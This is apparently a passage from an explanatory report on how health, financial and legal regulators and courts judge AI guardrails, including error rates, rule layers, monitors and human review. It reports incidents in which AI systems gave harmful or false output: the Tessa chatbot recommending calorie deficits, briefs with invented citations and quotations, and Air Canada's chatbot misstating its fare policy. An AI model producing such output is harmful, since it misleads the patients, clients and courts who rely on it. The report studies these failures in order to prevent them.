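The EU has no equivalent of the US exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. For all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer's evidence before the product can carry the CE mark.

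Prof. Valmed, a German assistant for health professionals, combines a language model with retrieval from a curated collection of medical documents. It received a class IIb certificate in 2025. The certificate shows that a notified body accepted the manufacturer's file for a stated purpose, but it does not give an error rate. Such files are mostly confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight the assessors gave to the retrieval. A hospital can ask the manufacturer for the clinical evaluation and repeat the most relevant tests on its own questions.

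Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) uses its AI Airlock programme to work out what evidence such products need. The pilot began in 2024 and included a system that answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines and a Philips tool that drafts the conclusion of a radiology report. In a controlled setting, manufacturers, the MHRA and health service staff examine problems such as invented statements. Taking part does not authorise a product, so a vendor cannot cite participation as approval of its guardrails.

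### What US states permit

States regulate who may practise medicine, and they can set conditions on the use of AI systems that the FDA has not authorised. In Utah's prescription pilots, guardrails such as Doctronic's drug list are conditions of use, and the evidence comes from physicians' reviews. Utah's agreements can relax only state rules, so they do not exempt a company from federal device law.

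An Illinois law of August 2025 prohibits AI from conducting therapy with clients or making therapeutic decisions on its own. Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative work and, under certain conditions, for support such as preparing notes. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. The law makes no exception for chatbots with strong safeguards, so the rule base that two clinicians helped to write for mental-health chatbots would not make automated therapy legal there. With a ban, the state does not have to decide how much error is tolerable, but the ban also covers systems that might be better for someone than having no therapist.

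### A physician between the model and the patient

Google tested a less restrictive arrangement in 2025 with a version of its diagnostic system AMIE. The system questions the patient by text chat but withholds individual medical advice. It then writes a summary, a proposed diagnosis and a treatment plan, which a physician can edit before anything goes to the patient. The physician does not have to be present during the conversation.

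Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Google compared the system with two groups working under the same restriction, one of physicians and the other of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. In the study's ratings, the system did better than both groups at taking histories, summarising cases and proposing diagnoses and plans. The final decisions, after a supervising physician's review, were also better. The clinicians may have been at a disadvantage, because they do not normally take a history without giving advice.

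The guardrails in this arrangement differ in strength. Ordinary code can enforce the rule that no treatment plan leaves the system without a physician's approval. But during the conversation, a language model checks whether a reply contains individual advice, and it can be wrong. Even if none of 60 conversations had contained such advice, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 5%. The study also cannot show how carefully a physician would read a plan when tired from reviewing many others that day.

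### Tessa

A person or regulator approves a particular version of a system. The US National Eating Disorders Association offered a chatbot called Tessa to help people at risk of eating disorders. University researchers had designed it to guide users through a fixed programme with prewritten replies. In a trial with 700 women, those who used the programme became less concerned about their weight and shape than those on a waiting list.

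In May 2023 users reported that Tessa was recommending weight loss and a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories, which can be dangerous advice for people with eating disorders. The association took the chatbot offline. Cass, the company that ran it, had added generative AI to its software, and the association said it had not known about the change. The trial's results no longer applied, because the women in it had used a programme that could send only prewritten replies.

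If Tessa was supposed to send only approved replies, a simple monitor could have enforced that original design, using ordinary code to compare each outgoing message with the approved list and block anything else. This would have stopped newly generated diet advice, though it would not have shown that every approved reply suited every user. The association would have needed to control the monitor, or at least receive its logs, because the company that changed the chatbot could have changed the monitor too.

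## What financial regulators accept

US bank examiners look at how a bank chose, tested and controls its software, and whether the bank obeys lending and securities laws. They do not authorise each program before customers use it, whereas the FDA does this for medical devices. A loan refusal letter must meet the same legal requirements whether a language model or an employee writes it.

### Model risk management

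In bank supervision, a model is a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into an estimate. A typical example is a credit-scoring system that estimates an applicant's chance of default. Model risk is the possibility that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions by relying on such estimates.

From 2011 banks managed this risk under a Federal Reserve letter called SR 11-7. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps four practices from the old:

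- **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers examine the model's design, data and assumptions. A model built from the records of salaried borrowers may not suit the self-employed.
- **Outcomes analysis.** The bank compares predictions with what happened. If a model gave each of 5,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, the bank expects about 200 defaults. With independent defaults, chance would typically move that number by about 14, so 260 defaults would suggest that the model is wrong or the economy has changed.
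- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank keeps checking performance as its customers, products and markets change.
- **Effective challenge.** Experts with enough independence to criticise the model, and enough influence to get it changed, review it throughout its life.

The guidance sets no maximum error rate, so each bank chooses its own thresholds. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Departing from it will not by itself draw supervisory criticism, but the agencies can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

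### Language models and rules fall outside the guidance

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The definition of a model also excludes deterministic rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A system that refuses loans and writes the rejection letters is therefore only partly covered.

| Component | Covered by the 2026 guidance? |
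|---|---|
| Credit-scoring model | Yes |
| Non-generative classifier that scores letters for misleading statements | Probably |
| Language model that drafts the letter | No |
| LLM judge that reviews the draft | No |
| Code that compares the letter with the scoring record | No |

Excluding rule-based code from the guidance does not mean that the agencies accept it as proof of compliance. Banks must still choose suitable controls for whatever the guidance leaves out. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, supports excluding generative AI but criticises the agencies for offering no alternative guidance. The article predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges these systems. The agencies announced a request for information on the subject in April. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2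 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners published in November, partly fills the gap. "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence in general, following the wording of a recent executive order. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework creates no new requirements for banks but indicates what examiners may consider.

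Examiners may judge a system's risk by its possible consequences, how much it does on its own and how closely people oversee it. For example, the OCC (2026) says that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. A bank could use the same reasoning to argue that a hard limit on payments lowers an agent's risk by capping the loss from a single mistake. A proof that the code applies the limit correctly would support that argument, but examiners may also want evidence that the limit keeps working after the software changes. Morrison Foerster adds that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

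State agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI examinations (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A small bank may therefore have to explain its chatbot to a state examiner even if it is outside the main audience of the federal guidance.

### A model the bank cannot inspect

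Under the federal guidance, if a vendor withholds its code, data or methods, the bank should still learn what it can about the product's design and development data, have someone validate the product, and compare its outputs with real results. For example, the bank can run a purchased scoring model on its own past borrowers and count how many defaulted in each score band.

Banks can use the same approach for language models, even though the guidance doesn't cover these models. A bank would learn little about whether its letters are accurate by reading a large language model's weights. For models that are hard to assess theoretically, the guidance allows other evidence of soundness, such as comparison with a second model. The bank can also use a sample of letters to set a statistical bound on errors, but it would need a new sample whenever the vendor changes the model.

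A rule layer reduces how much the bank relies on the vendor. If the bank's own code inserts the interest rate into every letter, a new language model cannot change the rate. The bank needs new samples only of the text the model writes. A contract that requires the vendor to give notice of updates helps the bank know when to take those samples.

US rules on vendors may soon change. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) shows that the agencies were still collecting comments on a new version in November.

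### A refusal letter with exact reasons

US law gives people who are refused credit a right to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses credit, the notice must give the principal reasons or explain how to request them. "You did not reach our qualifying score" is not specific enough. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and the official commentary says that giving more than four is unlikely to be helpful.

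Suppose a bank's scorecard awards points for five factors and the bank refuses anyone who scores below 530. An applicant scores 390. The commentary allows the bank to find the principal reasons for refusing her by comparing her points on each factor with either the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or the average for all applicants. The figures below are invented.

| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
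|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Late payments | 90 | 140 | 50 | 165 | 75 |
| Card balances compared with limits | 60 | 130 | 70 | 128 | 68 |
| Length of credit history | 85 | 95 | 10 | 115 | 30 |
| Income compared with debts | 120 | 115 | none | 130 | 10 |
| Recent credit applications | 35 | 60 | 25 | 62 | 27 |

If the bank gives three reasons, comparing the applicant with people who barely passed produces card balances, late payments and recent applications. Comparing the applicant with all applicants produces late payments, card balances and length of credit history. Regulators accept either list, so a program can only ensure that the reasons exactly match the method the bank chose.

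If a language model receives the three reasons and writes the letter freely, it may turn one late payment into "several missed payments" or add that her income was too low. The bank can prevent this by keeping the reasons out of the model's hands:

1. The scoring software saves the applicant's points and the version of the scorecard. Ordinary code selects the three largest shortfalls.
2. The code looks up a sentence that compliance staff have approved for each factor, such as "Your card balances are high compared with your credit limits."
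3. The language model writes the greeting and a paragraph on how to contact the bank. It never sees the reasons, and it leaves a marked space for them.
4. The code inserts the approved sentences and the notices required by law. Before sending the letter, it confirms that the name, date and reasons match the saved record, and it sends any mismatch to a person.

The bank then has proof that the reasons listed in every letter match the output of its chosen method. This proof assumes that the code and the approved sentences are correct, that the bank sends no letters by any other route, and that the scorecard made the decision. If an employee instead refused the application because they could not verify the applicant's income, the scorecard's reasons would be wrong. The employee would have to record the real reason, and the code would have to use it.

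The guarantee also doesn't cover the paragraph the language model writes. The model isn't given the reasons, but it might still write "a higher income would have helped", which would add a false reason. A validator can catch some of these sentences, and staff can read a sample of letters to estimate how many remain. If the model can only choose from approved paragraphs, code can check the whole letter exactly, but templates would do almost the same job.

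Reasons are harder to define for machine-learning models that do not simply add points. Suppose a model refuses an applicant only because she has both a late payment and high card balances. Removing either would reverse the decision, so there is no single correct way to divide the effect between them. Statistical methods divide it by convention, and their ranking of the reasons can depend on which applicants they use for comparison.

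Code can prove that the letter matches such a method's output, but the bank also needs evidence that the output reflects how the model made its decision. In January 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported on examinations of credit card lenders, some of which used scoring models with more than 1,000 input variables. Its examiners told lenders to test whether their methods identified the right reasons.

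A refusal can be unlawful even if the letter to the applicant gives the exact reasons for it. The applicant's credit file may contain someone else's late payment, or the scorecard may discriminate against a protected group, and the letter would still list the factors correctly.

### Messages and advice from brokers

FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, reminded its members in June 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also imposes duties on these firms.

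| Duty | What a rule layer can enforce | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A qualified supervisor approves most retail communications before use (FINRA) | Hold the message until an authorised person approves it | Whether that person read it carefully |
| Communications are fair and balanced (FINRA) | Block phrases such as "guaranteed profit" and require a risk statement | The overall impression |
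| Recommendations are in the retail customer's best interest (SEC) | Require a current client profile and exclude products above a risk limit | Whether another product would have served the client better |
| The firm keeps business communications for at least three years (SEC) | Save each message before sending it and prevent early deletion | Whether the saved message followed the other rules |

A rule layer is most useful for record-keeping, because a program can check whether it has saved a message. FINRA's annual oversight report of December 2025 suggests that firms log prompts and outputs and track which version of a model they used. If a client complains about a chatbot's advice, the firm can find out what the model was asked and which version answered.

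It is difficult to approve a chatbot's messages in advance. FINRA treats a written message as a retail communication if it reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A message to fewer people counts as correspondence, which firms must supervise but need not always approve beforehand. Suppose 1,000 clients ask about the same fund and receive almost the same answer. A program can count identical answers, but a language model may word each one differently, and it is unclear how similar answers must be to count as one communication. The firm can avoid this problem by restricting the chatbot to standard answers that a supervisor has approved for common questions.

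Deciding what is in the client's best interest takes more judgement. A program can compare risk ratings, but it cannot establish that the client understood the questionnaire or that she won't need the money for a house next year.

### Testing in Britain and written guidelines in Singapore

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has mostly applied its existing rules to AI, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Its AI Live Testing programme lets firms try a system under real conditions with the regulator's support. The first group, announced in December 2025, included Monzo, NatWest and Santander.

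The firm and the FCA can discuss which measurements matter for a particular product. For a debt adviser, these might include how often the system misses signs that a customer is in difficulty. The FCA learns how such systems behave with real customers. The firm remains responsible for the results, and taking part does not certify the system.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its final guidelines on managing AI risk on 7 October 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that they cover all financial institutions and all AI technologies. Unlike the US guidance on model risk, they therefore include language models. Firms must make clear who is accountable and manage risks throughout a system's life, but can adapt how they do this to their own risks.

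The MAS guidelines are not yet in effect. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on controls over a system's life cycle from 7 October 2028. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms are responsible for AI in their services even if another company developed or runs it. A Singapore bank therefore cannot use its vendor's guarantee to excuse an incorrect letter.

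MAS is more cautious about agents. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS will consult firms in 2027 on what further guidance they need. In November its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised consumers not to give agents the login details for their financial accounts. *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (AsiaOne, 2026) attributes this advice to a lack of safeguards to make agents act safely and within their users' instructions. A bank may be unable to tell an agent using a customer's login details from the customer, so a monitor built only for the bank's own agents would not apply to it.

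Singapore's guidelines are easier for developers to plan around because they apply to every firm and have fixed dates. The FCA's programme can give more specific feedback, but only to participants. Neither sets a general error rate below which a firm is sure to be compliant.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. It does the same for systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance, but not car or home insurance. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Since August 2026, customers have had a right to know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious.

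From December 2027, three of the requirements will bear directly on guardrails:

- **Accuracy.** The system must reach an "appropriate" level for its purpose, and its provider must state the level and how it measured it in the instructions for use.
- **Robustness.** The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backups.
- **Human oversight.** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, reject its output and stop it.

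The EU AI Act does not set a minimum accuracy for credit scores. Providers of credit and insurance systems can assess their own compliance, whereas makers of higher-risk medical devices need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organization designated to do this. If a provider follows the European standards written for the Act, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements those standards cover. The Act does not grant this presumption on the basis of a mathematical proof.

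A proof can still support part of a provider's case. For example, a lender could prove that its software never issues a refusal without an employee's approval. The lender would also have to show that employees have the time, training and authority to disagree. If they approve 400 refusals an hour, their oversight is probably worthless, even though the software follows the rule every time.

People also have a right to an explanation they can use. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that existing data protection law entitled her to learn how the procedure had used her data, and that a complex mathematical formula would not be a sufficient explanation. A solver's proof from a lender would be insufficient for the same reason.

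### Supervisory findings and penalties

The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) described banks as cautious in a spring 2026 report, finding that they generally kept guardrails around generative AI and kept people in the workflow, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was more critical in a 2023 report on bank chatbots, which described customers stuck in loops of unhelpful answers. It warned that a bank could break the law if its chatbot gave wrong information or failed to recognise that a customer was disputing a transaction.

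Checking each answer for accuracy can miss a dispute that the chatbot fails to pass on. Suppose a customer writes "I never bought this" and the chatbot correctly explains how card payments work. The answer would pass the check, but the bank would not have begun the investigation that the law may require. The bank also needs to test whether disputes reach the right department.

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general. The state alleged that Earnest had not done enough to test its automated lending for unfair outcomes and had sent some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusal. The check in the refusal-letter example addresses only the inaccurate reasons. The lender would have to compare results across groups of applicants to find unfair outcomes.

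None of these regulators treats a formal guarantee as sufficient evidence that a system complies with the law. A firm may also face charges for advertising more than its software can do. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. Delphia had advertised that it used clients' data to make its investment predictions, which it could not do. By the same standard, a bank could advertise that the reasons in its letters always match its scoring records if it had proved this, but "mathematically proven fair lending" would be a claim about the lending decisions themselves, which the proof does not cover.

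## What courts and legal regulators accept

A judge holds whoever signs a document responsible for its contents, whether a mistake came from a language model, a trainee or the client. Courts do not authorise the software that lawyers use to draft documents. A guardrail can help the signer find mistakes, but the signer still has a duty to look for them.

### The duty to verify

The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most US states have adopted in some form, explained in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) how these duties apply to generative AI. How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all if the tool's summaries of a smaller set proved accurate. But before filing anything in court, the lawyer must review the citations and analysis and correct any errors. The ABA therefore accepts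 a measured error rate for some internal work but not for statements to a judge. It gives no sample size or maximum error rate, and its opinions are only advisory.

Courts apply the duty whatever the source of the error. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina held a lawyer responsible for invented authorities "regardless of how they came to appear in the brief". England's High Court took the same view in June 2025, in a case where a solicitor had relied on his client's research and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist.

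Judges disagree about whether courts need a separate rule for AI. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed one and then dropped it. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) explains in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the rules already require accurate filings. The court used its existing powers to fine a lawyer $2,500 for a brief with 16 invented quotations and for evasive answers about how she had written it.

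The Florida Supreme Court's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) changed the state's general rule for court filings. Anyone who signs a filing now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", whether or not they used AI. The change took effect in June 2026.

Other courts have written rules or guidance specifically for AI. Connecticut's state judges now require filers to independently verify AI-generated citations and evidence, under threat of sanctions that could end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. New York's courts require lawyers to verify every citation and document the check, but not to disclose their use of AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026).

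The strictest of these rules comes from the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver. From the start of 2027, lawyers and people who represent themselves must certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that the court may disregard the affected argument, strike the document or dismiss the appeal if the rule is violated. An automated lookup can do a first check, but a firm should not assume that glancing at a list of citations that passed it counts as human verification.

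### Invented cases and invented quotations

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. Two lawyers had used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six judgments that did not exist. When the court asked for copies, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin has collected such cases in *AI Hallucination Cases* since 2023. His list includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The first count below comes from Willison's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), the third from AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), and the last from the legal-software vendor Vaquill (2026).

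| Date | Cases on the list |
|---|---:|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| Mid-June 2026 | 1,600 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 (1,492 in the United States) |

The list grew by about 114 cases a month between the first two dates and by about 152 a month from May to October 2026. Yet Henderson reports that Charlotin found fewer cases with invented citations this year and credits better models and greater awareness. Both could be true, because the totals count cases by when Charlotin added them, and recent additions may include older decisions. Some additions also involve false quotations or bad arguments rather than invented cases.

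The list cannot provide an error rate, because it includes only mistakes that a court noticed and nobody has counted the accurate filings. It also includes many people who represented themselves. After excluding them and judges, Elrod found 239 US cases involving lawyers on the list in February 2026. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate British list, which includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October.

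Elrod observes that AI mistakes are now often false quotations or false statements of law attributed to real cases, and that these are harder to recognise than invented cases. Checking only that each case exists will miss them.

### A brief drafted with a specialist tool

Hallucination rates of 17% to 33% measured in 2024 suggest that legal research products that retrieve real cases can still produce such errors. In May 2025 a court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay $31,100 over a brief in which about nine of 27 citations were wrong. The lawyer who prepared the outline had used two Westlaw products, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, as well as Google's Gemini, so it is unclear which tool caused the errors.

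The source of the errors is clearer in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026). A court-appointed lawyer was appealing the longer sentence his client had received for leading others in a drug offence. A member of his staff uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, which drafted the brief, and the lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges became suspicious when they saw the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

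Every authority in the brief was real, but three quotations did not appear in the sources it cited. The brief also misdescribed two earlier cases:

- It claimed that the court had reversed a similar increase in *Washington*. In fact, the court had upheld it.
- It claimed that the court had cancelled an increase in *Anthony* because there was no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone. The court did cancel the increase, but because of how the lower court had counted the participants. The defendant had admitted directing others.

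The lawyer accepted responsibility. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. It held that citing real authorities did not excuse him, and that he should not have left the checking to staff. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

### Checking a court filing

A firm can divide the checking between software and a lawyer. Software is better at exact comparisons, and running it first saves the lawyer from looking for cases that do not exist.

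1. **List the authorities.** When the draft is finished, software extracts every citation and quotation. A person adds those it missed, such as a later reference to "*Washington*" without a volume number. The list will not include a statement of law that has no citation, so the lawyer must look for those separately.
2. **Look up each case.** The software finds the volume and page in a case database and compares the name, court and year. The comparison matters because the reference for one of the invented cases in *Mata* led to a different, real case. If a lookup fails, a person searches elsewhere, since databases have gaps. A pass shows that the case exists, but not that it is relevant.
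3. **Match each quotation.** The software takes the judgment from the database, never from the drafting tool, and searches it for the quoted words. Lawyers mark changes with square brackets and omissions with an ellipsis, so the software has to search for the pieces between these marks. This creates a loophole. If a judgment reads "the court may not impose sanctions", the quotation "the court may … impose sanctions" passes. A genuine sentence may also come from a dissenting judge.
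4. **Check the later history.** A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a case, shows whether a court has overruled it. Very recent decisions may be missing, and a case can remain good law on one point after losing its authority on another.
5. **Read the cases.** For each citation, a lawyer establishes what the court decided, on what facts and for what reason, then compares this with the sentence in the brief. The lawyer records the passage that supports the sentence. Another lawyer might still read the case differently. Reading the cited cases also won't reveal an important case that the brief left out, so the lawyer has to search for authorities against the client too.
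6. **Compare the facts with the court record.** The brief in *Fletcher* stated that nobody had served a formal motion for sanctions, although the other side had done so. The lawyer needs to check such statements against the documents in the case, which may themselves be incomplete or disputed.
7. **File the version that passed.** Software calculates a fingerprint of the file, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone edits the text. The filing system refuses any file whose fingerprint does not match or whose list has an unsigned entry. This proves that the lawyer signed off every entry, but not that the lawyer read carefully.

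In *Farris*, step 2 would have found no errors. Step 3 would have caught all three invented quotations if the database included the federal sentencing guidelines, since one quotation was attributed to their commentary. Catching both misdescribed cases would have required a person to read them. A program that compared recorded outcomes could have flagged *Washington*, where the court upheld the increase, but it would have passed *Anthony*, where the court did cancel it. In *Fletcher*, a text search could have caught the 16 invented quotations, but the lawyer would have had to find the five other misstatements.

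If the model replaces a quotation that failed a check, the lawyer has to read the case again, because the new quotation may be genuine but have little to do with the argument.

The record of these checks is useful if a judge asks questions later. The court in *Farris* ordered the lawyer to explain who wrote the briefs, whether they had used AI and how they had checked the citations. He also had to supply a copy of every authority from Westlaw or LexisNexis. A firm that followed the procedure would already have this information and the copies.

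### Garfield AI

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a law firm that provides its services through AI. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

Garfield acts only for claimants. New Law Journal's *AI law firm gets regulatory approval* (2025) reports that each letter costs £2 and that the system also prepares claim forms, settlement letters and replies to incoming documents. The system guides clients through the process up to trial.

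The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm* quotes the SRA as saying that the firm's system "will not be able to propose relevant case law", which the regulator considers a high-risk area for language models. The firm also does not advise clients on whether they are likely to win, and the system takes a step only after the client has approved it.

Named solicitors at Garfield remain accountable for the firm's professional standards. Solicitors Journal's *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm* adds that the solicitors are also responsible for the system's outputs and that the firm planned extra monitoring during its launch. Like every law firm the SRA regulates, Garfield must have insurance. A client who loses money through a bad letter therefore has someone to claim against, which no guardrail can provide.

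The narrow task makes many of the important facts easy to check. Suppose a business customer owes £4,000 and is 90 days late. UK law allows interest on late commercial payments at eight percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate. With a base rate of 4%, the interest is

£4,000 × 0.12 × 90/365 = £118.36

Ordinary code can calculate this amount, insert it into the letter and check that the claim is below £10,000. The amount is right if the invoice and dates are right, which the client can confirm. A general legal assistant would need checks like these for every area of law.

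The ban on case law prevents the type of mistake that makes up most of Charlotin's list. Ordinary code could enforce much of the ban by blocking any text that looks like a case citation, though a letter could still misstate the law without citing a case. The ban also disadvantages clients less than it would in a higher court, because small claims usually depend on whether someone delivered the goods and whether the customer paid. The £10,000 ceiling limits how much a client can lose on one claim.

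Some of the work still requires interpretation. If the customer writes "we'll pay when you replace the broken ones", the system has to classify the message as a dispute about the goods. A model that classifies it as a promise to pay could draft the wrong reply, and a busy client might approve it.

Supervision may also have to change as the firm grows. A solicitor who spent five minutes on each £2 letter would bring in £24 an hour, so the firm is unlikely to be able to afford to check every letter for long. The solicitors could instead read a random sample and use it to calculate a statistical bound on the errors, with a separate sample for disputed claims.

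The SRA's announcement gave no error rate for Garfield. The authorisation shows that the regulator was satisfied with the firm's controls and with who would be accountable for its work. The regulator said it would monitor the firm closely and expected more like it to follow. Garfield was considering expanding next into small claims over housing repairs, where the evidence would include the state of a building as well as invoices and dates. The tests that supported its use for debt letters would be little evidence of how well it would handle those claims.

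### Air Canada's chatbot and DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

A business that is not a law firm can also be liable for the information its software gives people. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about flights after his grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page on the airline's website saying that the reduced fare was not available after travel. Air Canada refused the refund.

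In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes, rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

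A link to the right source therefore did not protect Air Canada from liability for a wrong answer. A support checker that compared the answer with the linked page might have caught the contradiction. The tribunal asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and the airline gave it no information about how the chatbot worked. Test results and a record of the guardrails would have given Air Canada evidence for its defence. However, the tribunal did not say how much testing would be enough, and its decision does not bind other courts.

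The US company DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer", which drafted legal documents for consumers. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, challenged this advertising. It alleged that the company had never tested whether the output matched the work of a human lawyer and had not employed any lawyers to assess its quality.

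Under US advertising law, a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. So the FTC did not have to show that a particular document had harmed a customer, whereas Moffatt had to show that a particular answer had cost him money. DoNotPay could have compared its product with a lawyer by having lawyers blind-grade documents from both, for each type of document it sold. Garfield's narrower service requires much less such testing.

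DoNotPay settled without admitting the allegations, and the FTC finalized the order in early 2025. The company had to pay $193,000 and warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal services. It may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence that it does.
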